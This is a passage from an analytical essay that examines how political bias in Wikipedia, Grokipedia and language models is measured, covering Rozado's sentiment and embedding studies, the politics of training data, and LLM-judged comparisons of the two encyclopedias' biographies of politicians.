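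This test covers only outlets that Wikipedia cites, so it cannot show whether editors pass over conservative outlets that are just as accurate. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how often editors cite each outlet with how much usable reporting it publishes. The scores also describe an outlet's followers, not its articles. A citation to *The Guardian* for a football result counts as much toward the average as one on abortion.

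### The dispute over the list of sources

Critics blame Wikipedia's table of "perennial sources", which rates news outlets. In February 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, compared the table with ratings from AllSides, a company that rates outlets from left to right. According to AllSides, the group found that Wikipedia's editors rated none of 29 right-leaning outlets "generally reliable". They rated 22 as generally unreliable or worse and reached no consensus on five.

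The count depends on which outlets one calls right-leaning. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an article critical of the table, names *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Weekly Standard* as conservative American outlets with the top rating. But Groseclose and Milyo's method put the *Journal*'s news pages to the left of *The New York Times*. *Perennial sources list* gives *The Daily Telegraph*, a conservative British newspaper, as an example of a source that editors consider generally reliable.

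The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* concedes an imbalance but complains that the Media Research Center never asked why. One possible reason, as with the ratings that Senator Cruz criticised, is that the outlets differ in accuracy. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) examined the news sites that people on the left and right linked to on Twitter. In all six countries with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites for reliability, the right linked to less reliable sites. This makes the explanation plausible, but the sites people share on Twitter may not be typical of the outlets in Wikipedia's table. Critics who distrust Wikipedia's judgment of reliability may also distrust NewsGuard's.

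*How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* notes that Wikipedia editors rate the *New York Post*, a right-leaning tabloid, unreliable and the *New York Daily News*, a left-leaning one, reliable. Counting the serious errors in a random sample of articles from each would be a closer test of whether the ratings follow accuracy.

People also disagree about how much force the table has. Wikipedia's page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* describes itself as an information page, not a policy, and warns that context matters. Sanger, in *Abolish source blacklists*, replies that editors treat it as strict but unofficial policy. He wants Wikipedia to allow citations of the excluded outlets again. Comparing how often editors cited an outlet before and after its rating would show who is right.

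### Why Wikipedia and the press are not independent baselines

Whatever explains the imbalance, an examiner should not count Wikipedia and the press as two independent baselines. Jimmy Wales has acknowledged that Wikipedia relies on established media, according to *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* (Olohan, 2025), an article on the Media Research Center's own website. Some journalists, in turn, use Wikipedia in their work. Yang and Colavizza also cite a randomised trial in which Wikipedia influenced scientific research, so academia is not fully independent of Wikipedia either.

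How much a second baseline adds depends on how far its errors match those of the first. If two baselines are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as precise as the average of

2 / (1 + *ρ*)

independent baselines. With *ρ* at 0, the two count as two. With *ρ* at 0.8, they count as only 1.1. The true figure for Wikipedia and the press is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be near zero on current politics, where Wikipedia's editors have few other sources.

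Wikipedia and the press are not interchangeable, because Wikipedia's editors choose among news outlets and also use books and journals. Another encyclopedia can have a different mix of sources. Grokipedia, for example, draws on more right-leaning news outlets than Wikipedia does, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026).

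### Rozado's study of sentiment in Wikipedia

Citing liberal outlets would matter less if editors removed the slant when they wrote the articles. Greenstein and Zhu tested the articles by counting partisan phrases. Rozado's 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute measured sentiment instead:

1. He collected 1,628 political terms, mainly the names of politicians, judges, journalists, news outlets and think tanks. He took most of them from existing lists, which left him little room to pick names that suited a conclusion.
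2. He searched a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2022 for every paragraph that contained one of the terms.
3. He drew up to 200 paragraphs for each term and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo label how each one used the term, as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).
4. He compared the average for left-leaning terms with the average for right-leaning ones.

Right-leaning US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors and journalists all had more negative averages than left-leaning ones. So did right-leaning American news outlets and prime ministers of Western countries. In a separate round of labelling, GPT-3.5 linked right-leaning terms more often with anger and disgust, and left-leaning terms more often with joy. Rozado called the overall tendency "mild to moderate".

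The pattern did not hold for American think tanks, where he found no difference, or for British members of parliament, where the difference was negligible. He suggested that think tanks provoke weaker emotions than journalists do, and that British politics is less polarised than American politics. Individuals on the same side also differed widely. Bayer points out that the prime minister with the most negative score, Tony Abbott, and one of the two with the most positive, Scott Morrison, were both Australian. They also led the same centre-right party.

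Rozado's significance tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. He entered senators and governors under two terms each, such as "Bernie Sanders" and "Senator Sanders", and two terms for one person are not independent observations. This does not affect the size of the differences, which he found substantial in most categories.

### Criticisms of the sentiment study

Rozado tried his method on 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", and got the expected results. But Bayer notes that Rozado seems to have skipped the usual step of comparing the model's labels with those of human experts. Such a check matters because, in Bayer's sample of the data, GPT-3.5 gave the Yankee Institute, a think tank in Connecticut, positive and negative labels in paragraphs that express no opinion of it. The label was positive in a paragraph that lists the boards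 on which one of the institute's fellows serves, and negative in one that says a trade union had "clashed" with the institute.

Random mistakes of this kind would make a real difference harder to detect but would not create a false one. A more serious possibility is that GPT-3.5, which leaned left on Rozado's orientation tests, labelled the same wording more negatively when it came with a conservative's name. Repeating the labelling with every name replaced by "the politician" would test this.

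Bayer also questions Rozado's assumption that an unbiased encyclopedia would treat left-leaning and right-leaning terms with equal sentiment on average. Wikipedia's rule requires a fair summary of reliable sources, and those sources may treat the two sides differently. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations in Rozado's study are American, although Wikipedia is an international encyclopedia. Bayer mentions a study of Germany and France that found a small to medium bias in coverage against centre-left members of parliament.

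Negative sentiment may also reflect negative events. A paragraph that reports a governor's conviction for fraud will be negative however neutrally an editor words it. If one party's politicians had more scandals or lost more elections in the years covered, an accurate encyclopedia would show a gap in sentiment between the parties.

Rozado also answers a related objection, that conservatives are more prone to negative emotions and Wikipedia merely reports what they say. He replies that other studies dispute this claim and that conservatives often report being happier than liberals. He also told GPT-3.5 to label how the text used a name, not what the person said. None of this addresses the governor's conviction. To do so, he would have to compare paragraphs about the same kind of event, such as a conviction or an election victory, for politicians of both parties. Lott and Hassett used official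 figures for a similar purpose in their study of economic headlines.

### From Wikipedia's word associations to OpenAI's

Rozado then looked for the same pattern in one of OpenAI's models, using *word embeddings*. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which a program computes from the company the word keeps in a body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, *u* and *v*, is their cosine,

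cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

He computed embeddings from all of Wikipedia and, for each category, combined those of the left-leaning terms into one pole and those of the right-leaning terms into another. He then measured how close 1,756 emotional words, half positive and half negative, were to each pole. For example, if "generous" had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the left pole and 0.25 with the right, it would lean left by 0.05. In most categories, the positive words were closer to the left pole and the negative words to the right. When he repeated the analysis with OpenAI's embeddings, he found a mild to moderate correlation between the two sets of associations.

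Rozado thought Wikipedia's influence on the models was the most likely explanation. OpenAI has said that it trained earlier models on Wikipedia, and the associations in the 2022 Wikipedia could hardly have come from OpenAI. But he acknowledged that a third factor could have influenced both.

The press is an obvious candidate for a shared influence on Wikipedia and language models, since Wikipedia's editors cite it and developers probably train models on it. Let *P* be how favourably the press writes about a politician, and let Wikipedia's treatment be *P* + *a* and the model's *P* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are influences unrelated to *P* or to each other. If *P*, *a* and *b* all have the same variance, Wikipedia and the model will have a correlation of 0.5 even though neither affects the other. One would therefore expect a moderate correlation even if the model had been trained on the newspapers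 that Wikipedia's editors read but not on Wikipedia itself.

Rozado could have narrowed the possible explanations by computing a third set of embeddings from newspapers alone. If the associations in Wikipedia's embeddings still predicted those in OpenAI's after he controlled for those in newspapers, the case that Wikipedia was a source of OpenAI's slant would be stronger. The finding would still apply only to embeddings and not to ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI offers the embedding model he used as a separate product.

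By 2025 Rozado was more cautious. He wrote that Wikipedia, news articles and academic papers probably make up only a small part of the training text, which also includes blogs and social media, and that the source of the lean in base models (those that have had only pretraining) "remains an open question". He added that these sources' share of the *political* text would be more informative. A source that supplied 2% of all documents would supply 10% of the political ones if 30% of its documents were political, compared with 6% of documents overall.

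### The politics of training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, but a few developers publish theirs. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) after removing code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included everything non-political.

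| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, post-training on example replies | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, post-training on preferred replies | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

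Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by the widest margins in post-training. The classifiers may understate the imbalance, because on a test set of news articles with human labels they identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known lean of the outlet, which needs no classifier, and found more from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones in the pretraining data for OLMo 3 and Falcon 2.

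These figures support the view that models learn from left-leaning text, but they do not show how much of that text comes from Wikipedia, the press or universities, or that a one-to-one ratio would be neutral. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what is in their data, and do not argue for equal balance.

They also compared the data with the models' opinions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored the data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and dividing by the total of the two. To measure the models' opinions, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting guides. The average correlation between a model's opinions and its data's scores was 0.88.

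That is high, but each correlation rests on only eight issues, so the margins of error are wide. For Falcon 2, the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining sets also closely resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's correlation with its own data is 0.88, and that data's correlation with another set is 0.96, then the model's correlation with the other set must be at least 0.71, even if it never trained on that set. The match therefore cannot show that a model got its opinions from its own training data. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

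*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The researchers searched five collections of pretraining text for documents about each case and had a language model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight chatbots for their own views. The chatbots' answers matched the pretraining text strongly, but did not match American public opinion closely and had no significant match with post-training data. Only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, had definitely trained on the exact collection they searched.

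### Whether the lean comes from pretraining or post-training

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), however, concluded that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. The researchers put questions from two large surveys of American voters to base and finished versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the scale for the 2022 survey, where strong Democrats average −3.06, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored close to voters who favour neither party, while Llama's was already at −1.73. The finished versions of all three scored around −2.75. Qwen moved furthest left, by 3.4 points, and Llama least, by 1.0. The 2024 survey gave similar results.

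Base models are hard to test, however, because they do not reliably answer questions. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, also found base models near zero and finished versions further left in three model families. On their measure, as on the Political Compass, a score of zero need not mean that a model is moderate. For each side's statements, they subtract the share a model disagrees with from the share it agrees with, then compute

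(score on right-wing statements − score on left-wing statements) / 2

A model that agrees with every statement scores 1 on both sides and zero in total. One Llama base model scored as moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its "opinion" and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond".

Aldahoul and colleagues swapped the order of "support" and "oppose" and found that their base models gave mostly the same answers, so the models were not just picking the first option. But a model that tended to answer "support" to every proposal would also pass that check, and it would look centrist if the survey mixed liberal and conservative proposals.

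In 2024, Rozado called it paradoxical that base models showed no strong preferences on political orientation tests although finished models did. A year later he tried methods that do not require a base model to choose an answer. He had six base models write policy proposals and comments on public figures, then measured the partisan phrases, viewpoints and sentiment in the text. All three measures showed a mild lean to the left, weaker than in finished chatbots. He warned that the incoherence of base models' text may hide some of their lean, which would make post-training appear to add more than it does.

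The findings of Ceron and Aldahoul can be reconciled because a correlation measures whether two sets of opinions rise and fall together, regardless of how strong they are. If post-training made all of a model's opinions five times as strong, their correlation with its pretraining data would stay the same. A base model can therefore have the same pattern of opinions as its data, but so weakly that it scores near the centre. Post-training can then push it far to the left by strengthening those opinions. In Ceron and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3's opinions pointed the same way at every stage and differed only in strength. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a similar build-up in the same model, using a measure of bias that is not a left-right score. That measure rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after training on example replies and 51.5% at the end.

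Most likely, pretraining gives a model a weak lean and post-training makes that lean stronger and more consistent. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because the leading companies do not release the base versions of their chatbots.

Post-training can strengthen a model's lean for reasons other than the politics of the people who rate replies. The example replies may lean left, as OLMo 3's do. Post-training may also teach a model to answer coherently, which would reveal a lean it already had. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier research in which training models to be more truthful strengthened the left lean of the larger ones. Defenders of expert consensus could see this as a sign that some of the lean reflects accuracy, while critics could answer that someone had to decide which statements counted as true.

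### An experiment that could identify the cause

To find the cause, researchers would have to change the training text and keep everything else the same. They could pretrain four versions of a model: one on a full collection of text, one without Wikipedia, one without news and one without either. They would also have to remove copies and close paraphrases of the excluded text, since many websites reuse Wikipedia's articles, and replace everything they removed with the same amount of other text. They would then post-train one copy of each version in the standard way and another only on non-political tasks such as cooking and programming. Repeating each combination several times would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

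Invented scores for four of the eight combinations, with negative numbers on the left, show how to read the results:

| | Standard post-training | Non-political post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining text | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Without Wikipedia | −0.27 | −0.08 |

Here Wikipedia moves the model left by 0.03 with standard post-training and by 0.02 without political examples, while the political examples move it left by about 0.20 in either row. With these numbers, the political examples would account for much more of the lean than Wikipedia. If the scores in the non-political column had also been near −0.30, the lean would have come from pretraining, and post-training would only have made it visible.

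Another method, which takes less compute, is to continue pretraining an existing base model on extra text from one source. Xu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did this with political text. The method can show that a kind of text can shift a model's slant, but not that it did so in the original pretraining, when that text was mixed with everything else.

The versions without news are needed because Wikipedia repeats so much of what the press reports. A model trained without one of these sources can still learn the same slant from the other. If removing either source alone changed little but removing both moved the model towards the centre, a researcher who had tested them only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither contributed to the slant.

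## Whether Grokipedia, written to correct Wikipedia, is more neutral

xAI launched Grokipedia, Elon Musk's answer to the slant he saw in Wikipedia, on 27 October 2025. The company's model Grok writes the articles and also rules on changes that readers suggest. Most comparisons of the two encyclopedias find that Grokipedia's political articles are to the right of Wikipedia's. Four language models, including Grok, also rated Grokipedia the less neutral of the two. That verdict depends on the models' idea of a neutral article, because a difference between two encyclopedias does not show which is closer to neutral.

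### What Grokipedia took from Wikipedia

According to Adair, Musk said programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia had 885,279 articles at launch, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects received roughly 69% of its page views that month. Triedman works part-time for a branch of Wikimedia, though the study was independent of it.

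The researchers downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia and found that 56% of its articles carried a notice saying the text was adapted from Wikipedia. To measure how much Grok had changed the text, they split the articles into short passages, computed an embedding for each and compared it with its closest match in Wikipedia. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice were also partly copied. For example, one about an Indian power station repeats Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

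Grok rewrote articles on disputed subjects far more often than other articles. Among articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics, 93% lacked the notice that marks content copied from Wikipedia, compared with 44% of all articles. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite an article if it had many references or if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. Only the rewritten articles are useful for comparison, because a copied article adds no independent evidence about whether Wikipedia's version is fair.

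### The halt in updates and the restart

Grokipedia now has more than six million articles, most of which hardly anyone reads. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the site stopped changing on 24 April 2026, after an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting in the sample of pages they checked, including one to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported at the end of September that Grok was checking entries and handling suggestions again.

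The halt is relevant to Yasseri's argument that bias does less harm where readers can see and contest it. Grokipedia publishes a log of suggested changes, but after the March rewrite the log listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even though some of the new text was still in the articles. An examiner could not rely on the log to find out how an article acquired its slant.

Grokipedia's readership is modest, at an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026. It also reaches people through other AI systems, which had cited it about 356,000 times by March, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia.

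### Four language models as judges

The largest study of Grokipedia's neutrality towards politicians is *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which Filippos Vlahos, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University published in July 2026. It covers 1,394 people who served in national governments between 2016 and 2023 and had usable articles in both encyclopedias. They come from 145 countries, and only 75 are American.

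The researchers described each politician's ideology using nine scores for the politician's party, on matters such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. The scores came from V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate political parties. Using expert scores meant that language models did not both define the ideologies and judge the articles. A politician who disagrees with their own party will have the wrong scores, but such errors should not favour either encyclopedia.

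Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the French model Mistral Medium 3.5 then read every article. Each model rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in the politician's favour), with 0 meaning neutral. Across all four models, 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of the ratings of Wikipedia indicated some bias.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
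|---|---|---|
| Claude | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| Average | 39.0% | 29.7% |

All four judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but they differed widely on how common bias is. Claude found it in about two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles and DeepSeek in a tenth. The headline percentages therefore depend heavily on which models are the judges. Without Claude, they would be 23.7% for Grokipedia and 17.9% for Wikipedia, and the gap would shrink from 9.2 percentage points to 5.8.

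The judges disagreed mainly about how strict to be. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, but their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time. They were unanimous on a third of the Wikipedia articles and a seventh of the Grokipedia ones. A study that used only one judge could have reported either that nearly all of Wikipedia's articles on politicians are neutral or that most are biased, depending on which judge it used.

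### Which politicians each encyclopedia favours

When the judges found bias, it was more often for the politician than against, especially in Grokipedia. To find out which politicians benefited, Vlahos and colleagues estimated the effect of each ideological score while holding the other eight constant.

Economic policy mattered most in Grokipedia. Its articles were 0.22 points more favourable to politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further right on economics, equivalent to about one article in five moving up a step on the scale. Articles were also more favourable to politicians from parties committed to democratic norms (by 0.12), and less favourable to those whose parties support LGBT equality (by 0.10), oppose populism (0.07) or support women's equality at work (0.05).

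In Wikipedia, politicians whose parties support LGBT equality got ratings 0.08 more favourable. Those whose parties are open to immigration got ratings 0.04 more favourable, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Critics of Wikipedia can cite this as evidence of a lean towards social liberals, but the lean is small, and parties' economic policies made no measurable difference.

Vlahos and colleagues also report that ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's. Those figures are too high because they also include differences between the judges, such as Claude's tendency to find favourable bias. The separate effect of each score is a better guide.

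Length may account for some of the overall gap, because a longer article gives a judge more sentences to object to and the analysis does not control for length. Grokipedia's articles in this sample averaged about 6,500 words, down from 15,500 in its first version. In Greenstein and Zhu's comparison of Wikipedia and *Britannica*, length accounted for much of the difference. Length alone seems less likely to explain why Grokipedia is more favorable to the economic right.

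### Whether the judges' standard favoured Wikipedia

Vlahos and colleagues modelled their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's rule partly because Grokipedia offers none. When they repeated some of the ratings without that definition, 86% stayed the same, and another 8% changed only in strength, for example from somewhat to strongly favourable.

This check removed only part of the definition, because the list of possible answers in the second set of instructions still described a neutral article as one with "balanced treatment of controversies" and a neutral tone throughout. About 50 of the 800 repeated ratings changed direction, and the paper does not report whether the changes helped one encyclopedia more than the other. Nearly all of them would have had to change in Grokipedia's favour to close the nine-point gap, which is unlikely. Some ratings would probably have changed even under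 the original instructions, since models answer partly at random.

Grok's verdict also rules out the explanation that the judges marked Grokipedia down because a rival had written it. Vlahos and colleagues further conclude that the ideological patterns come from the articles and not from the judges. That does not follow, because four models trained on much the same text could share a bias.

Suppose that the judges tend to mistake a fair article about an economically right-wing politician for a flattering one, and that this error adds *j* to the measured effect of economic policy. If *w* and *g* are the true effects in Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the study's results mean that

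*w* + *j* = −0.005 and *g* + *j* = 0.221

Subtracting one from the other gives *g* − *w* = 0.226 for any value of *j*. The study is therefore good evidence that Grokipedia is kinder than Wikipedia to the economic right, but the position of each encyclopedia depends on the judges:

| Judges' error (*j*) | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Closer to even treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.005 | +0.221 | Wikipedia |
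| 0.108 | −0.113 | +0.113 | Neither |
| 0.221 | −0.226 | 0 | Grokipedia |

Nobody has measured *j*, and Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the ratings against those of human readers. Some error in this direction is plausible, since most models lean left on political tests. Wikipedia would keep its advantage unless the error were at least about half as large as the difference between the encyclopedias.

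Researchers could estimate the error by giving the judges invented biographies that differ only in the politician's policies, such as whether a minister cut or raised taxes. If the judges rated the tax-cutter's biography as more flattering, the difference would come from the judges. An easier check, which the paper does not do, would be to calculate the effect of economic policy separately for each judge. If Grok and Claude produced similar figures, a left-wing error that only some models make would be a less likely explanation.

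### How Republican and Democratic biographies differ

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (November 2026), Philipp Koch and Alexander Posztos split the biographies of American politicians into sentences and scored each one, rather than asking a model for an overall verdict on neutrality. They used Political DEBATE, a program that classifies political text, to estimate the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's *lean* is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability, so higher numbers are further right.

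In one example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 prohibiting most abortions, but Grokipedia begins its sentence by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program estimated the probability of a conservative author as almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026 the researchers compared 1,162 biographies in the two encyclopedias.

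| Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia | 572 Republicans | 590 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biographies further right | 89% | 53% |
| Change in probability of a conservative author | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in probability of a liberal author | +0.002 | +0.043 |
| Average change in lean | +0.126 | +0.001 |

The Democrats' average hardly moved because their biographies contained more of both conservative-sounding and liberal-sounding text, and the two increases cancelled out. Among all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, including those of athletes and musicians, the average change in lean was only 0.002. The shift is therefore specific to politics and not a general effect of Grok's writing style.

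The pattern persisted after the March rewrite. On 8 November 2026, five days after the midterm elections, the average change was 0.125 for the same Republicans and zero for the same Democrats. As a check that does not depend on the classifier, Koch and Posztos also counted partisan phrases from Congress, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done for newspapers. Republican phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but biographies of Democrats showed no such difference.

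### A steeper slope and a shift to the right

Koch and Posztos could compare the biographies of 1,022 politicians with their DW-NOMINATE scores, which use votes in Congress to place members on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In both encyclopedias, biographies of more conservative politicians lean further right, but the lean rises about twice as much in Grokipedia, by 0.437 for each unit of the score compared with 0.210 in Wikipedia. The ratio was similar within each party, among current members of Congress and among articles of similar length in the two encyclopedias.

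They describe this as stretching the political spectrum. For a politician with a score of *x*, the difference between Grokipedia's lean and Wikipedia's is about

0.067 + 0.227*x*

A Republican at +0.5 therefore moves 0.18 to the right and a Democrat at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Democrats more liberal than −0.30 tend to move left, while more moderate Democrats move right, as Republicans do.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum "rather than favoring a party". Their formula supports the stretching, but it also shifts a politician at the midpoint of the voting scale 0.067 to the right. They suggest that Grok may write about politicians in the voice of their supporters. That would explain why the most liberal and most conservative politicians move apart, but not why a moderate Democrat would sound more conservative.

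They also looked for signs that Grokipedia helps Musk's political allies. The 27 Republicans in races where his campaign group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in other expensive races. The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test can rule out a large extra shift but not a small one.

### Describing a position or taking a side

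The study's main weakness, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge, is that the classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions. "She voted to ban abortion after six weeks" is a fact about a conservative politician, but the classifier may still label its author conservative. This confusion probably explains much of Wikipedia's own slope of 0.210.

Grokipedia could have a steeper slope simply because its articles contain more about what politicians believe. Suppose a senator's Wikipedia biography has 100 sentences, ten of which neutrally report conservative positions. If the program scores each of the ten at 1 and the rest at 0, the lean is 0.10. A Grokipedia biography of the same length that has 20 such sentences and fewer about the senator's childhood has a lean of 0.20, although both are neutral. Comparing only articles of similar length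 does not remove this problem, because their contents can still differ.

The DeWine sentence shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. He has long opposed abortion, so the added phrase is accurate and relevant. But "pro-life" is the movement's own name for its position, and an opponent might have written "anti-abortion". To learn how much of the difference comes from such wording, people would have to read the sentences and mark which report a position and which endorse it.

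The two large studies also partly disagree. The Ghent judges found Grokipedia less favourable to politicians well to the left on economics, while the American study found that Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal Democrats sounded more liberal. The difference may come from the countries covered, or from the American classifier treating a report of a politician's position as support for it.

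### Sources, praise and controversy

Other comparisons examine what Grokipedia cites and what it puts first, mostly in its original version. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sources Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while "generally unreliable" ones made up 2.9% and 5.4%. Musk rejects those ratings, so the comparison would not persuade him. A set of scores combining several outside ratings is stronger evidence, and it gave a similar result. Sources in the upper part of that scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the encyclopedias cite.

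Grokipedia also relies less on the press and more on academia. Wikipedia's 100 most-cited websites include 40 mainstream news outlets and two academic sites, while Grokipedia's include 29 and 19. Some of Grokipedia's other sources are much weaker. About a thousand of its citations link to conversations with the Grok chatbot, including one in which a user asked it to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Even Sanger, reviewing the first version, traced several errors to bad sources that Grokipedia had repeated uncritically.

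The group at Trinity College Dublin that found more right-leaning news outlets in Grokipedia compared nearly 18,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles. The shift in news sources was mainly in articles on religion, history, politics and literature, according to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*.

Hadad and colleagues studied the opening sections of articles, which are often all that people read. They had a language model mark sentences that praised the subject or dwelt on controversy. The two encyclopedias tended to praise the same people, but there were clear exceptions in American politics, such as Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, who received more praise and less controversy in Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grokipedia gave more prominence to criticism than Wikipedia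 did in its articles on two politicians on the left, Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal. They chose those two because the articles differed so much from Wikipedia's, so the examples do not show how common this is.

Grokipedia also takes a side in the dispute over the press. Its article on media bias in the United States defined the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major outlets, while Wikipedia's article opened with the history of partisan newspapers and the rise of professional standards. Whether or not Grokipedia's definition is correct, it states the conclusion of the press's critics before presenting any evidence.

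### From difference to distance

The studies mostly agree that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia on politics, but that difference can be used to argue that either one is more neutral. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) scored six pairs of articles on controversial topics and found that both encyclopedias mostly framed the topics in left-leaning ways, Grokipedia somewhat less so. If zero on the paper's scale is truly neutral, Grokipedia was closer to the centre, whereas the Ghent judges put Wikipedia closer. Six pairs are too few to settle the matter, and scoring more would not help unless both sides accepted the scale.

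A fair biography of an American politician has to report what the politician stands for, so the ideal slope on Koch and Posztos's measure is probably above zero. Wikipedia is closer to the ideal if that slope is below 0.32, the midpoint between the two encyclopedias' slopes, and Grokipedia is closer if it is above 0.32. Koch and Posztos do not estimate the ideal slope.

Someone who believes that Wikipedia leans left could therefore accept all these measurements and argue that Grokipedia has corrected it, but the steeper slope makes that argument harder. If Wikipedia placed every politician's biography 0.067 too far left, a correction would move them all right by 0.067 and leave the slope at 0.210. It would not push the most liberal Democrats further left. Defending the steeper slope as a correction would require arguing that Wikipedia makes politicians in both parties sound too moderate,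 which is a different complaint from Musk's.

The encyclopedias can be compared on accuracy without defining a political midpoint. Adair checked each one's article about him. Wikipedia's had 700 words and no errors, but it also had no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's had 5,600 words and 32 errors, and a second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. One person's biography is too little evidence to generalize from, and an accurate article can still be one-sided. But an error count across a few hundred randomly chosen articles would produce a result that neither critics nor defenders could dismiss as political opinion.

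To compare framing, researchers could take passages in which both encyclopedias report the same event, such as DeWine signing the abortion law, and show them to Democrats and Republicans without naming the sources. The readers would say whether the writer of each passage had taken a side. If both groups found the same version fairer, that would be evidence that it is more neutral, and this evidence would not depend on Wikipedia's rule or a language model's judgment.

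## How the verdict on a model changes with the baseline

Two studies from 2025 had conflicting results for Google's models. Rozado combined four measures of political lean and ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most left-leaning of 20 chatbots. In the other study, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from eight companies' models and found Google's the least slanted. The studies may have tested different versions, but they also used different baselines. Rozado's baselines included the language of Congress and the midpoints of questionnaires, while the raters relied on their own sense of what was slanted.

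### The midpoint of a questionnaire

Most chatbots score left of zero on political orientation tests, as Rozado found in 2023 and again in 2025. The score shows bias only if the test's designers put zero in a neutral place and the chatbot's answers to forced-choice questions resemble what it tells people in ordinary use.

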